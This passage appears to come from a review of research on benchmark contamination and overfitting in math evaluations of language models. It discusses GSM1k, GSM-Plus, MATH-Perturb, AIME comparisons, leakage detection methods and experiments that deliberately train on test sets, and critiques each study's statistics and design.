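| LLaMA-2-70B → Xwin-Math-70B | 25.4 | 22.8 |
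| Mistral-7B → Math-Shepherd-Mistral-7B-RL | 43.5 | 39.0 |

Between 83% and 91% of each gain carries over to questions that the models can't have seen. The shortfall is clearly more than chance only at 13B, where it is 7.4 points with a standard error of about 2.5. So most of what these models gained was real skill at grade-school word problems.

GSM1k can't show how far that skill extends, because a model that had learnt only GSM8K-style problems would pass it easily. When Li, Wang and colleagues trained a later Xwin-Math model on GSM8K-style questions alone, it scored 22% on the Hungarian school exam. A test like GSM1k would probably not have revealed this weakness.

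### Checking whether a model knows the test by heart

A drop on new questions doesn't reveal its cause. To find out whether memorisation was responsible, Zhang and colleagues measured how strongly each model expected the exact text of GSM8K's test set. For a text of *c* characters, divided into tokens (words or parts of words) *x*₁, *x*₂ and so on, they computed

$$\frac{1}{c}\sum_i \log p(x_i \mid x_{<i})$$

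This is the average log-likelihood per character, which is higher if the model has seen the text before. Models with higher values tended to have larger drops, with a correlation of 0.36 (*p* = 0.03). The paper describes 0.36 as a rank correlation in one place and as *r*² in another. It is probably the rank correlation, because an *r*² of 0.36 would mean a correlation of 0.6, which would have a much smaller *p*-value with a few dozen models. If so, likelihood accounts for only about 13% of the variation in the size of the drops.

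Likelihood and score drop are only loosely linked. Mixtral-8x22B had the lowest likelihood and its instruction-tuned version the highest, but their scores fell by similar amounts, 2.0 and 2.6 points. Math-Shepherd had one of the largest drops and a fairly low likelihood. The Llemma models had a high likelihood and almost no drop, although their public training data contains a few GSM8K questions. Zhang and colleagues suspect that some developers caused drops without any leak, by collecting training data similar to the benchmark or by choosing checkpoints according to their GSM8K scores.

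Xu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Benchmark Leakage in Large Language Models*, looked for exposure without writing new problems. They had ChatGPT reword GSM8K and MATH examples three times, and compared how well 31 models predicted the original and reworded text, using perplexity and 5-gram accuracy. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-likelihood per token, so a lower value means the model gave the text a higher probability. To measure 5-gram accuracy, they cut each example off at five different points and checked whether the model produced the next five tokens exactly.

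If a model's 5-gram accuracy is, for example, 38.5% on the original training examples and 21.5% on the reworded ones, the relative fall is 44%. Xu and colleagues calculate the relative fall for the test examples in the same way and subtract it from the training figure. This removes most of the effect of ChatGPT's style, so a large positive remainder suggests that the model trained on the benchmark's training questions. The Aquila2, InternLM-2 and Qwen families had the largest remainders, while those for LLaMA and Mistral-7B were close to zero.

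A large remainder is therefore not a sign of cheating. The method is worse at detecting leaked test questions, which are the more serious problem. If a model has trained on both the training and test questions, the two falls cancel and the remainder is about zero, as it is for a model that has seen neither.

Checking individual examples gives a little more evidence. Qwen-1.8B completed all five passages correctly in 223 GSM8K training examples, 67 MATH training examples and 25 of the 3,000 MATH test examples that Xu and colleagues sampled. But the check only works if the model saw the text in its original form. Aquila2-34B had accidentally been trained on the entire GSM8K test set, and the check failed to detect this because the model wrote "The answer is" where GSM8K has a row of hash signs.

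*Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models given the first 60% of a problem could supply the rest word for word. The problems came from MATH-500, a subset of 500 MATH problems, and several newer sets, including papers from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME).

| Problems completed exactly (%) | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveMathBench (May 2025) |
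|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 54.6 | 20.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The related model Qwen2.5-7B, given only "For how many positive integers n > 1 is", continued "it true that 2²⁴ is a perfect nth power?" and gave the correct answer, 7. This is very hard to explain unless the model had memorised the problem, particularly as it cannot do the same with problems published after its release.

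Memory of this kind can also make a useless training method look good. Other researchers had found that reinforcement learning (RL) improved Qwen's math scores even when the rewards were random. Wu and colleagues reproduced this for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, then repeated the training on newly generated arithmetic expressions, where only correct rewards gave steady gains. They attribute the difference to contamination, which is plausible, but long expressions with decimal answers are very different from MATH-500 problems, and they also needed a different reward formula. New competition-style problems would have been a better control.

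The completion test can wrongly suggest that a model has seen a problem before. Anand (2026), in *How Much Is Left Matters*, ran it on seven models with problems from AIME 2026, which none of them could have seen. Given 80% of each problem, the models completed 6.2% exactly, often because little remained except a stock request such as "Find m+n". At 60% there were no exact matches, which supports the table above. The test can also miss real exposure. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B is a fine-tuned version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but it completed only 2.6% of MATH-500. Anand suggests that such a model may keep the benefit of contamination after losing the ability to recite the questions.

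### A new exam every year

Competitions are a ready source of new questions. AIME has 30 problems a year, and its organisers try to keep the difficulty steady, though nobody matches the exams question by question as Zhang and colleagues did. *MathArena* (Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) used human results to correct for differences in difficulty between years. If a score of 10 put a contestant in the top tenth one year and a score of 8 did so the next, it treated those scores as equal.

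After this correction, many models did 10 to 20 points better on AIME 2024 than expected from their AIME 2025 scores, and QwQ-32B-Preview did about 40 points better. The gaps were much smaller for a less famous contest, the Harvard–MIT Mathematics Tournament (HMMT). This points to contamination of AIME 2024, although problems that are harder for people aren't always harder for models. Even a new exam can include problems that aren't entirely new. Balunovic and colleagues found eight of the 30 AIME 2025 problems online in a similar form, and most of those eight were easy.

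*A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* compares the same two years for models that had gone through RL or SFT. It reports a sharp fall for the RL models and concludes that they overfit. LIMR, for example, scored 30.7% on AIME 2024 and 7.8% on AIME 2025. But its starting model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, also fell, from 20.7% to 8.7%, so about half of the drop has nothing to do with RL. The gain over the starting model is more informative:

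| Model | Starting model | Gain, AIME 2024 | Gain, AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIMR (RL) | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | +10.0 | −0.9 |
| Oat-Zero-7B (RL) | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | +7.3 | +0.1 |
| Open Reasoner Zero (RL) | Qwen2.5-7B | +16.4 | +15.7 |
| DeepScaleR (RL) | R1-Distill-1.5B | +8.3 | +8.0 |
| Open-RS1 (RL) | R1-Distill-1.5B | +0.2 | −1.0 |
| OpenThinker-7B (SFT) | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | +18.2 | +18.7 |

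The gains of LIMR and Oat-Zero disappear on the new exam, while those of Open Reasoner Zero and DeepScaleR are almost unchanged. The starting model may matter more than RL itself. LIMR and Oat-Zero both started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which could reproduce the ends of six AIME 2024 problems, and RL may have taught them to make better use of what it had memorised. SimpleRL-Zoo is a partial exception, because it applied RL to the general Qwen2.5-7B but still gained 10.7 points on the old exam and only 4.3 on the new one.

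Open-RS1's developers had reported large gains, but the gains disappeared over ten runs. *A Sober Look* recommends averaging at least ten runs on a test this small. Moving the same model to a different computing cluster also changed its AIME 2024 score by up to 8 points.

Running a model more times on the same problems reduces the randomness in its results but adds no new problems, as *Lexicographic Multi-Objective On-Policy Distillation* (2026) points out. LIMR's 10-point gain amounts to three problems, however many times the testers run them. Balunovic and colleagues ran each model four times and treated all the answers as independent when calculating their margins of error. If a model always gave the same result on the same problem, the true margins would be twice as wide.

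A model can also score lower on new questions for reasons other than memorisation. In *Token Budget Saturation and Mechanistic Early Detection of Reasoning Non-Convergence* (2026), a model scored 58.5% on AIME problems from 1983 to 2024 but 36.7% on AIME 2025. It finished only 11 of the 30 new problems, and got all 11 right. The paper attributes the drop to harder problems that the model couldn't finish, not to memorisation. This explanation is reasonable but not conclusive, because a model might also finish a problem sooner if it remembered the solution.

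The 2026 contests provide a cleaner test of some RL methods. *Seirênes* (2026), which trains models to reason despite distracting information, raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's score on AIME 2026 from 5.3% to 17.8% and Qwen3-4B-Instruct's score on the February 2026 HMMT from 31.9% to 39.4%. Both starting models came out before the contests, so memorisation during pretraining can't explain the improvement. The gains amount to only three or four problems on AIME and two or three on HMMT.

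AIME is now too easy for the strongest models. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a follow-up from the MathArena team, reports that GPT-5.5 scored 97% on both AIME 2026 and HMMT. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) lists scores of 97% to 99% on AIME 2026 for three models, including its own. These models came out after the contest, so the problems may have been in their training data. *Beyond Benchmarks* still recommends such contests for smaller models and for testing new training methods, where there is room to improve and researchers can choose a starting model that is older than the exam.

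## Altered versions of benchmark questions

GSM1k was expensive to write, and nobody could be certain that its questions were exactly as hard as the old ones. A cheaper method is to change one thing in each existing test question, such as its numbers, its wording or the quantity to solve for, and compare a model's answers to both versions. The two versions describe the same situation in nearly the same words, so they differ little in topic or style.

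What a failure means depends on how the question was changed. A model that has memorised an answer will fail when the numbers change, because the right answer changes too. A model that has memorised a method can still solve the question with new numbers, but may fail when it needs an extra step. Adding a fact with an irrelevant number causes errors in a model that has learnt to use every number in the question, which usually works on GSM8K. Many of these changes also make the question harder, so even a model that had never been trained on the benchmark would lose some points.

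### Eight changes to a question about eggs

*GSM-PLUS* (Li, Cui and colleagues, 2024) contains eight altered versions of each of GSM8K's 1,319 test questions, 10,552 in total. In one of the original questions, Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest for $2 each, so she makes (16 − 3 − 4) × 2 = $18 a day.

| Change | Janet's question afterwards | Answer |
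|---|---|---|
| New numbers | 20 eggs; she eats five, bakes with six and charges $3 | 27 |
| Longer numbers | 1,600 eggs; she bakes with 400 | 2,394 |
| Fractions and decimals | She eats 1/4 and charges $2.50 | 20, if 1/4 means a quarter of the eggs |
| Extra step | She also uses two eggs for a hair mask | 14 |
| Reversal | She makes $18 a day; what does an egg cost? | 2 |
| Rewording | Same facts in other words | 18 |
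| Distraction | She feeds two eggs to her parrot, and a neighbour replaces them | 18 |
| Missing fact | Nobody says how many eggs the ducks lay | None; the model should point this out |

GPT-4 drafted the altered questions, and human annotators corrected about 19% of them. 97% of GPT-4's rewording drafts passed, compared with 30% of its reversal drafts.

Some odd questions remained among the altered versions. In one, a bush has 6 clusters of 20 raspberries and 67 loose ones. A bird eats 15 from one cluster, and a squirrel takes 3 clusters. The reference answer is that 112 raspberries are left, which assumes that the squirrel didn't take the cluster the bird had eaten from. If it did, 127 are left. GPT-3.5-Turbo left out the loose raspberries and answered 45, which is wrong in either case.

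Li, Cui and colleagues argue that the changes don't affect difficulty, because people scored 96.8% on a sample of the original questions and 98.8% on the altered versions. Both scores are too close to 100% to settle whether the difficulty changed. An extra subtraction barely makes a question harder for an adult, but it adds a step where a weak model can make a mistake.

Models' accuracy fell little when the questions were reworded or given new numbers, which counts against the simplest kind of memorisation. The hypothetical model that had memorised a quarter of GSM8K would lose 11 points when the numbers changed, but most real models' accuracy stayed almost the same. Adding steps to the questions lowered accuracy much more, and most models other than GPT-4 and GPT-3.5-Turbo lost over 40% of their accuracy.

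### MetaMath beside its base models

To compare models with very different scores, Li, Cui and colleagues use the performance drop rate, which is the share of its original accuracy that a model loses:

$$\text{drop rate} = 1 - \frac{\text{accuracy on altered questions}}{\text{accuracy on originals}}$$

MetaMath-7B scored 66.72% on the original questions and 44.35% on the altered ones, a drop rate of 1 − 44.35/66.72 ≈ 33.5%. The base models' scores fell by at least as large a proportion, so this drop alone doesn't show serious overfitting.

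| Size | Model | GSM8K | GSM-Plus | Drop rate (%) | Drop rate without missing-fact questions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | Base LLaMA-2 | 13.4 | 8.1 | 39.5 | 30.9 |
| 7B | MetaMath | 66.7 | 44.4 | 33.5 | 26.7 |
| 13B | Base LLaMA-2 | 25.4 | 16.6 | 34.8 | 25.6 |
| 13B | MetaMath | 70.8 | 48.6 | 31.4 | 24.3 |
| 70B | Base LLaMA-2 | 56.7 | 40.0 | 29.4 | 19.4 |
| 70B | MetaMath | 82.1 | 59.4 | 27.7 | 22.1 |

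With all eight changes, MetaMath's drop rate is lower than the base model's at every size. It should be clearly higher if fine-tuning on near-copies had mainly taught MetaMath the particular form of GSM8K's questions. The drop rate alone is therefore no evidence that fine-tuning caused overfitting.

The results are too noisy to show that fine-tuning made the models more robust. The base 7B model solved only about 177 of the original questions, so its drop rate has a standard error of about 5 points. The 6-point gap at 7B is only slightly larger than that and could be due to chance, as could the gaps at 13B and 70B.

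The result also depends on measuring each drop as a proportion of the model's original score. In percentage points, MetaMath-7B lost 22 and its base model only 5. Proportions are the better choice because a model that solves 13% of the original questions can't lose 22 points. But they don't make the comparison completely fair, since the few questions that a weak model solves are probably the easiest.

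At 70B, leaving out the missing-fact questions reverses the order. The two averages imply that MetaMath-70B flagged the missing fact about 25% of the time, while the base model almost never did. The scoring program looked for phrases such as "does not provide" or "cannot determine". The base models had eight solved examples in their prompts, and if all of those had answers, a base model that imitated them would always give an answer too. The missing-fact questions are a useful test of whether a model says that a question has no answer, but a weak test of arithmetic.

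The eight examples are also a problem for the other changes, because the math models answered without any. The examples presumably raised the base models' scores on both the original and altered questions, but nobody knows whether they did so in the same proportion. They could have lowered the drop rate by showing how to set out a solution, or raised it by suggesting that every question follows the usual pattern. Running MetaMath with the same eight examples would have been an easy check.

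Two of the eight changes, rewording and reversal, also favour MetaMath because Yu and colleagues used them to produce much of its training data. MetaMath had the lowest drop rate of the math models built on LLaMA-2-7B, with the others between 35.4% and 39.2%, but its training was also the most relevant to the test.

The paired answers tell us more than the averages. Li, Cui and colleagues report how often a model solved both an original and its altered version. Dividing this by the accuracy on the originals gives the chance that a model which solved an original also solved a version of it:

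| Size | Base LLaMA-2 | MetaMath |
|---|---|---|
| 7B | 30% | 57% |
| 13B | 39% | 58% |
| 70B | 57% | 64% |

At 7B, more than half of the altered questions that the base model answered correctly were ones whose originals it had got wrong, so its successes were close to haphazard. MetaMath was more consistent, but it still failed 43% of the altered versions of questions it could solve. The missing-fact questions and the added difficulty both contribute to that failure rate, but it is high for a model that scores 67% on GSM8K.

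### GSM8K-Backward

Yu and colleagues made their own altered test, GSM8K-Backward, with 1,270 backward questions based on GSM8K's test set. In one, the task is to find x when a robe takes 2 bolts of blue fibre and x% as much white fibre, for a total of 3 bolts. The white fibre must be 1 bolt, so x is 50. MetaMath got this right, while plain SFT answered 60 and RFT answered 2.

The MetaMath paper reports that other math models do much worse on the backward questions than on GSM8K, and that MetaMath outperforms them on both. The first result shows that practice at ordinary word problems doesn't automatically teach a model to work back from the answer. The second is not surprising, because the test uses the same two templates as the 110,000 backward questions in MetaMath's training data. The individual test questions were new to MetaMath, but their form was familiar, so this is an in-domain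 test for that model.

A smaller experiment in the same paper shows how much it can matter whether training and test questions have the same form. In the Game of 24, a player combines four numbers to make 24. With 2, 3, 4 and 12, one solution is (2 × 3 − 4) × 12. In a reversed puzzle, 24 replaces one of the four numbers, and the player has to make that number, as in (4 − 3) / (12 / 24) = 2. Yu and colleagues trained LLaMA-2-7B on either 6,052 ordinary solutions or the same number of examples with about a third reversed.

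| Training data | Ordinary puzzles solved | Ordinary and reversed puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary only | 10.2% | 3.0% |
| Ordinary and reversed | 12.0% | 8.1% |

Four-fifths of the second test consists of reversed puzzles, and the calculated scores on those alone are about 1% and 7%. On the 681 ordinary puzzles, the gain is only 1.8 points, which could be due to chance. Practice at reversed puzzles clearly improved scores on them, but any wider benefit was small.

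The reversed questions in GSM-Plus come closer to a fair test of backward reasoning, because they ask for the unknown in plain words, such as the price of an egg, and don't mention x. All the models that Li, Cui and colleagues tested, including MetaMath, lost a notable share of their accuracy on these questions.

### Correcting a faulty solution

Someone who understands a problem should also be able to spot a mistake in another person's solution. Li, Wang and colleagues (2024; not the Xwin-Math team) tested whether language models can do this in *Evaluating Mathematical Reasoning of Large Language Models*. They took correct solutions to problems from GSM8K and the harder MathQA and had GPT-4 put one mistake into each. They used nine types of mistake, with 100 cases of each type per dataset, or 1,800 in all.

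In one problem, Tony walks 4 miles to a store at 2 miles an hour on Sunday, and runs there at 10 miles an hour on Tuesday and Thursday. The trips take 120, 24 and 24 minutes, so the average is 168 / 3 = 56 minutes. One faulty solution is correct until the last step, where it gives 168 / 3 as 55. Another treats an hour as 50 minutes and gets 49.3. The models had to decide whether a solution contained a mistake, find the first wrong step, name the type of mistake, and correct it.

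Among the open models, only MetaMath did well when asked simply to solve the GSM8K questions. MetaMath and the other math models all had low accuracy on the four new tasks. Li and colleagues conclude that these models can solve problems but "lack comprehensive reasoning abilities", and suggest that MetaMath's high GSM8K score may be due to overfitting.

A simpler explanation is that MetaMath-7B may not have followed the prompt, regardless of its mathematical ability. Its fine-tuning data consists entirely of questions followed by solutions, and nothing in it resembles a request to judge someone else's work. If the model had solved each GSM8K problem again instead of following the prompt, it should have reached the right final answer about two-thirds of the time. A low correction score therefore suggests that it copied the faulty steps or gave its answers in a form the scorer did not count.

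The results for LLaMA-2-13B-chat, a version of LLaMA-2 trained for conversation, show how much depends on the request. Every GSM8K case in the following comparison contained a mistake:

| Task | How often LLaMA-2-13B-chat reported a mistake |
|---|---|
| Name the type of mistake | 84.3% |
| Say whether there is a mistake | 16.6% |
| Find the first wrong step | 2.7% |
| Correct the mistake | 0.8% |

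The model can't have detected the mistakes in one task but missed them in another. It scored 0.0% on correcting GSM8K solutions, although it had no special math training that could have narrowed its skill. Gemini Pro, a much stronger model, corrected at most 25% of GSM8K cases with the ordinary prompts but 84% when the prompt named the type of mistake.

Li and colleagues also did not test the base models, so the experiment can't show that MetaMath lost any ability. Base LLaMA-2 may never have been able to correct solutions. The low scores are consistent with a loss of instruction-following, a loss of mathematical skill, or no loss at all. A test that needs no instructions could help distinguish these explanations. For example, researchers could check whether MetaMath and its base model each give "168 / 3 = 56" a higher probability than "168 / 3 = 55".

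### New numbers or a new method

Changing numbers is easy to automate, so several groups have built benchmarks that turn each problem into a template. A program fills in random values and works out the answer, which lets a tester generate as many versions as they want. *MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) lists GSM-Symbolic, which varies the names and numbers in GSM8K questions; Functional-MATH; and Putnam-AXIOM, which is based on a university competition. If a model does much better on the published version of a problem than on most of the random ones, it has probably seen the published one.

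Functional-MATH's developers reported relative drops of 58% to 80% for the models of the time, the best of which was GPT-4. Huang and colleagues found no drops that large in newer models and take this as a sign of progress. But the two groups tested different models on different problems, so their results aren't directly comparable.

A model that has learnt a fixed method for a problem can pass such tests. Huang and colleagues therefore altered 279 of the hardest MATH problems in two ways. A simple change keeps the original method of solution valid, while a hard change edits the text just as little but makes that method fail. Twelve doctoral students wrote the new versions and made sure that every answer differed from the original.

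In one original problem, ten people sit at a round table and three are chosen at random to give a presentation. The task is to find the probability that the three sit in consecutive seats. There are 120 ways to choose three people and 10 of them are consecutive, so the answer is 1/12. In the hard version, the three present in order, and the first must sit next to the second and the second next to the third. The person in the middle must therefore also present second, which has a probability of 1/3, so the answer is 1/12 × 1/3 = 1/36. In one attempt, Claude 3.5 Sonnet treated the new condition as equivalent to the old one and answered 1/12. It was right in half of 20 attempts.

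| Model | Originals | Simple changes | Hard changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3 | 95.0 | 78.5 |
| GPT-4o | 67.0 | 62.0 | 39.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | 58.8 | 51.6 | 27.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 36.6 | 31.5 | 10.0 |
| MetaMath-13B | 21.2 | 7.5 | 5.7 |

Scores fall sharply on the hard versions, but these need more difficult mathematics, so much of the fall would happen without any memorisation. Huang and colleagues read 20 wrong answers from each of two models and attributed eight of o1-mini's (40%) and five of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's (25%) to using the original question's method where it no longer worked. These samples are small, and deciding why a model went wrong is partly guesswork.

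Another of their experiments holds the difficulty constant. They gave each model the original problem with its solution, then asked it to solve the altered version. This helped nearly every model when the changes were simple. When the changes were hard, models solved some problems they had failed before but failed others they had solved, and most gained less than 5 points overall. Some of the new failures are probably random variation between attempts, but the difference in results between simple and hard changes suggests that a familiar solution can mislead a model.

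MetaMath's result is the most informative. Its training data is built on MATH's training set, which is the source of 164 of the 279 problems. The other 115 come from MATH's test set.

| MetaMath-13B | Originals | Simple changes | Hard changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems from the training set | 32.3 | 7.3 | 4.9 |
| Problems from the test set | 5.2 | 7.8 | 7.0 |

MetaMath-13B solved 53 of the training problems but only 12 of their simple variants, a gap of 25 percentage points, or about six standard errors. The training problems don't seem much easier in general, because o1-mini and GPT-4o did about equally well on both groups. MetaMath had evidently memorised many solutions. It did no better on variants of problems it had trained on than on variants of problems it had never seen.

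This is stronger evidence of memorisation than anything in the DROP or GSM-Plus results. For these problems, MetaMath trained on about 21 examples per original question but did not learn a method that still worked when the numbers changed.

But this result doesn't show that MetaMath's score on the MATH test is inflated, because memorising training questions earns no points there. The sampled problems are also the hardest in the benchmark. MetaMath-13B solves 22.4% of the whole MATH test but only 5.2% of the test problems in this sample. Most of its correct answers are therefore on easier questions, where it may well have learnt something more general.

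### Base and instruction-tuned models in 2026

In *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?* (January 2026), Munjal, Christophe and colleagues compared eight base models with their instruction-tuned versions, which earlier studies often did not do. The models had between 0.6 billion and 1 trillion parameters. Instruction tuning trains a model to follow many kinds of requests, so it is broader than the math fine-tuning that produced MetaMath.

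On GSM8K, they found that the prompt could reverse the ranking. The scores below are percentages of questions for which at least one of 20 attempts was right:

| Model | Base, zero-shot | Tuned, zero-shot | Base, 8 examples | Tuned, 8 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 97.7 | 67.9 | 93.0 | 96.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | 97.7 | 67.0 | 96.2 | 97.4 |
| Llama3-3B | 56.7 | 61.9 | 73.9 | 81.3 |
| Llama3-70B | 90.8 | 58.2 | 95.4 | 91.5 |
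| Kimi-K2 | 98.9 | 67.6 | 97.9 | 95.8 |

The base version of Qwen3-14B led the tuned version by 31 points without examples but fell slightly behind it with eight. The order changed for three of the eight pairs, all of them Qwen models. For most of the others, the base model stayed ahead but its lead shrank to a few points.

Munjal and colleagues suggest that tuned models depend on examples to bring out their reasoning. The set-up offers a duller explanation, because the two kinds of model did not take the same test. The base models began each of their 20 attempts with a different word or part of a word, which led to varied answers. The tuned models sampled with almost no randomness, so their 20 attempts were probably near-repeats. This matters a great deal when one success is enough. If a model has a probability *p* of solving a question and its attempts are independent, its chance of at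 least one success in 20 is

$$1 - (1-p)^{20}$$

With *p* = 0.2, this is almost 99%. A model that repeats the same attempt 20 times stays at 20%.

The answer formats also differed. The tuned models had to put their reasoning and answer into a structured data format, while a small language model extracted the base models' answers from free text. Weak arithmetic does not easily explain why Kimi-K2, a model with a trillion parameters, scored 67.6%, especially since it scored 95.8% when given examples.

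The test of a shift in domain used MedCalc, a set of clinical calculations. With no examples in the prompt, the base model did better in six of the eight pairs, by 6 to 33 points. The differences in sampling and answer format also apply here, and some of the figures look wrong. The base versions of SmolLM-3B and Llama3-3B have identical scores in six of the seven categories. In every category, Qwen3-0.6B's base score with one example is the same as Qwen3-8B's base score with none. Somebody probably copied the wrong results into the tables.

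The paper reports results on altered questions only for tuned models. Kimi-K2 scored 94.2% on MATH-500 and 76.3% on the hard versions in MATH-Perturb, and the paper presents this drop as a sign that tuned models generalise poorly. But MATH-500 includes problems of every difficulty level, while the hard versions all derive from problems at the highest level, so any model would be expected to score lower on them. Without scores for the base models, readers can't tell whether tuning made the drop larger. The size of the drop also depends on the program that checks the answers. Qwen3-14B fell from 78.0% to 39.8% with one grader and from 84.4% to 68.1% with another.

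## Experiments that train on the test or its task on purpose

Outsiders rarely know everything a model was trained on, so a suspicious score usually has several possible causes. Some researchers therefore introduce one of these causes on purpose. They train models on the test questions, on the test's task, or with rewards that contain no information about the right answer, and measure how the scores change.

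### Giving every model the same preparation

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compared 56 base models, with 70 million to 70 billion parameters, on GSM8K and the multiple-choice knowledge test MMLU. They divided the models at November 2023, because developers' reports from about then start to mention practices such as adding instruction data to the pretraining text. To compare models of different sizes, they fitted accuracy *A* to the amount of computation *C* spent on pretraining:

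$$A = \alpha \max(0, \log C - c_e) + \theta N + r$$

Here *r* is the accuracy of random guessing, and *c*ₑ is the value of log *C* below which models do no better than chance. *N* is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so *θ* is the newer models' average lead at equal computation. This lead was 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

They then fine-tuned all 56 models on the same task-specific data. The MMLU data was about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks, and the GSM8K data was about 600,000 math examples, including MetaMath's. The newer models' lead disappeared because the older models gained far more from the extra training. This suggests that the newer models had already received similar training.

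To test this explanation, they recreated the lead using only older models. They trained a copy of each model on the task data for one pass and compared the copies with the originals. Then they fine-tuned both groups on the task data.

| Comparison | Lead on MMLU (points) | Lead on GSM8K (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Newer over older models | 7.3 | 19.1 |
| The same, after equal fine-tuning | 0.5 | 0.5 |
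| Older models with task training over those without | 8.6 | 22.3 |
| The same, after further fine-tuning of both groups | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Task training on its own can therefore produce a lead of about the right size, and giving everyone the same training removes it.

On multiple-choice tests, part of newer models' advantage comes from the format. The benchmarks ARC and HellaSwag usually score a model by which answer text it gives the highest probability, and newer models had no clear lead under that scoring. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues listed the options as MMLU does and asked the model to pick one, newer models led by 12.0 points on ARC and 11.4 on HellaSwag. Memorised questions can't easily explain this, since the questions were the same in both formats.

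They ran no such check on GSM8K. The newer models may really have been better at word problems, and the adjustment would erase that lead too. In the GSM1k comparison, math models kept most of their gains on new questions, so much of the 22-point lead in the table was probably real skill. The adjustment shows what models can do after equal preparation, which may differ from what they can do now.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues recommend this adjustment whenever models differ in their pretraining data. They found similar results for 36 instruction-tuned and chat models. The adjustment can change how models rank. Before it, the Qwen 1.5 models looked better than Llama 2 and Pythia, an older family of open models, but afterwards all three families performed about equally well for the amount of computation used to train them.

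A tester could apply the same method to DROP by fine-tuning LLaMA-2, MetaMath and WizardMath on the same DROP training questions before comparing them. If MetaMath's lead came from handling the answer format better, it should disappear. If the lead remained, math training had probably taught the model something that practice on DROP does not. If it disappeared, the result would be harder to interpret, because DROP's training questions also teach arithmetic.

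### Chained questions at 100 and 400 steps

Hosseini, Sordoni and colleagues (2024), in *Not All LLM Reasoners Are Created Equal*, paired GSM8K questions so that the answer to the first is a number in the second. In the first question of one pair, a third of 27 unicorns live in the Scottish Highlands and two-thirds of those are female, so the answer is 6. In the second, that answer is the size of Peter's locker in cubic inches. His locker is a quarter of the size of Zack's, which is half the size of Timothy's, so Timothy's is 6 × 4 × 2 = 48 cubic inches.

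If a model solves a share *S*₁ of the first questions and *S*₂ of the second ones when they appear alone, it should solve about *S*₁ × *S*₂ of the pairs. Hosseini and colleagues call the difference the reasoning gap:

$$\Delta = S_{\text{pair}} - S_1 \times S_2$$

A model that scores 90% on each kind of question should solve 81% of the pairs. If it solves only 60%, the gap is −21 points. Most models solved fewer pairs than their scores on the separate questions predicted, especially small models and those specialised in math. Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct scores above 80% on MATH but solved fewer than 60% of these pairs of school problems.

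Memorised answers don't seem to be the cause, because most models did about as well on the second questions, which had a changed number, as on the original GSM8K questions. Hosseini and colleagues found that models missed details, such as the word "each", when the prompt contained two questions.

They then fine-tuned the base model Gemma 2 27B on GSM8K's training questions, once with human solutions and once with correct solutions the model had written itself. In both runs, accuracy on the pairs rose during the first 100 steps but had fallen by step 400, while accuracy on GSM8K kept rising.

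A final score alone would hide this reversal. Suppose, with made-up figures, that accuracy on the pairs starts at 40%, reaches 55% at step 100 and drops to 48% at step 400. Someone who tested only the base and final models would see an 8-point gain and conclude that GSM8K training carries over to harder problems. Scores from several stages show that only the early training carried over, and that later training raised accuracy on GSM8K while lowering it on the pairs. A developer who chose the checkpoint with the best GSM8K score would pick step 400, which is worse than step 100 on chained questions.

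The scores over time don't explain the fall, however. Hosseini and colleagues call it task-specific overfitting, but the model may have forgotten how to handle a prompt with two parts, since it had trained only on single questions. They tested other models on two unrelated questions in one prompt and found little loss. Running the same test on this model at steps 100 and 400 would help separate the two explanations.

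### Tiny models trained on the test sets

In *Pitfalls of Evaluating Language Models with Open Benchmarks*, Hasan, Babar and colleagues (2025) deliberately cheated by training small versions of three older models, BART, T5 and GPT-2, on the test sets of HELM-lite, a public collection of ten tests. In one set-up, they trained on nine tests and held out the tenth. The smallest BART has 23 million parameters, about 300 times fewer than LLaMA-2-7B.

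| Test | Best model on the public leaderboard, May 2025 | Smallest BART |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 95.6 | 98.6 |
| MATH | 92.0 | 84.3 |
| NarrativeQA (questions about stories) | 80.4 | 96.0 |
| OpenBookQA (held out) | 97.2 | 0.0 |

A model can therefore get a near-perfect GSM8K score with practically no mathematical ability. The cheating is also easy to detect with any test the model hasn't seen. A larger BART model trained only on MMLU's test questions scored 89.7% on them but below 3% on each of the other nine tests.

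Such small models would have done badly on most of these tests anyway, so these failures don't show that memorisation damaged them. The zero on OpenBookQA, a multiple-choice test, is lower than random guessing would score, so the model was probably not answering in the right form. A 7-billion-parameter model that had memorised some of GSM8K would keep most of its other abilities, so the memorisation would be much harder to detect with a transfer test.

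### Reinforcement learning on the test set

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, asked how much a model gains from training on the test questions instead of the training questions. Their measure, the Oracle Performance Gap, is

$$\text{OPG} = \frac{P_{\text{test}} - P_{\text{train}}}{P_{\text{test}}}$$

where both scores are on the test set, *P*_test after training on that test set and *P*_train after training on the training set. They trained two Qwen2.5 models by reinforcement learning (RL) on four benchmarks, including HeadQA, which comes from Spanish medical exams, and DeepScaler, a collection of competition problems. For the 7B model:

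| Benchmark | Before RL | RL on training set | RL on test set | OPG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 68.8 | 74.8 | 74.4 | −0.5% |
| GSM8K | 88.4 | 91.1 | 91.8 | 0.7% |
| DeepScaler | 35.7 | 44.7 | 42.6 | −5.1% |
| HeadQA | 52.2 | 75.1 | 75.6 | 0.7% |

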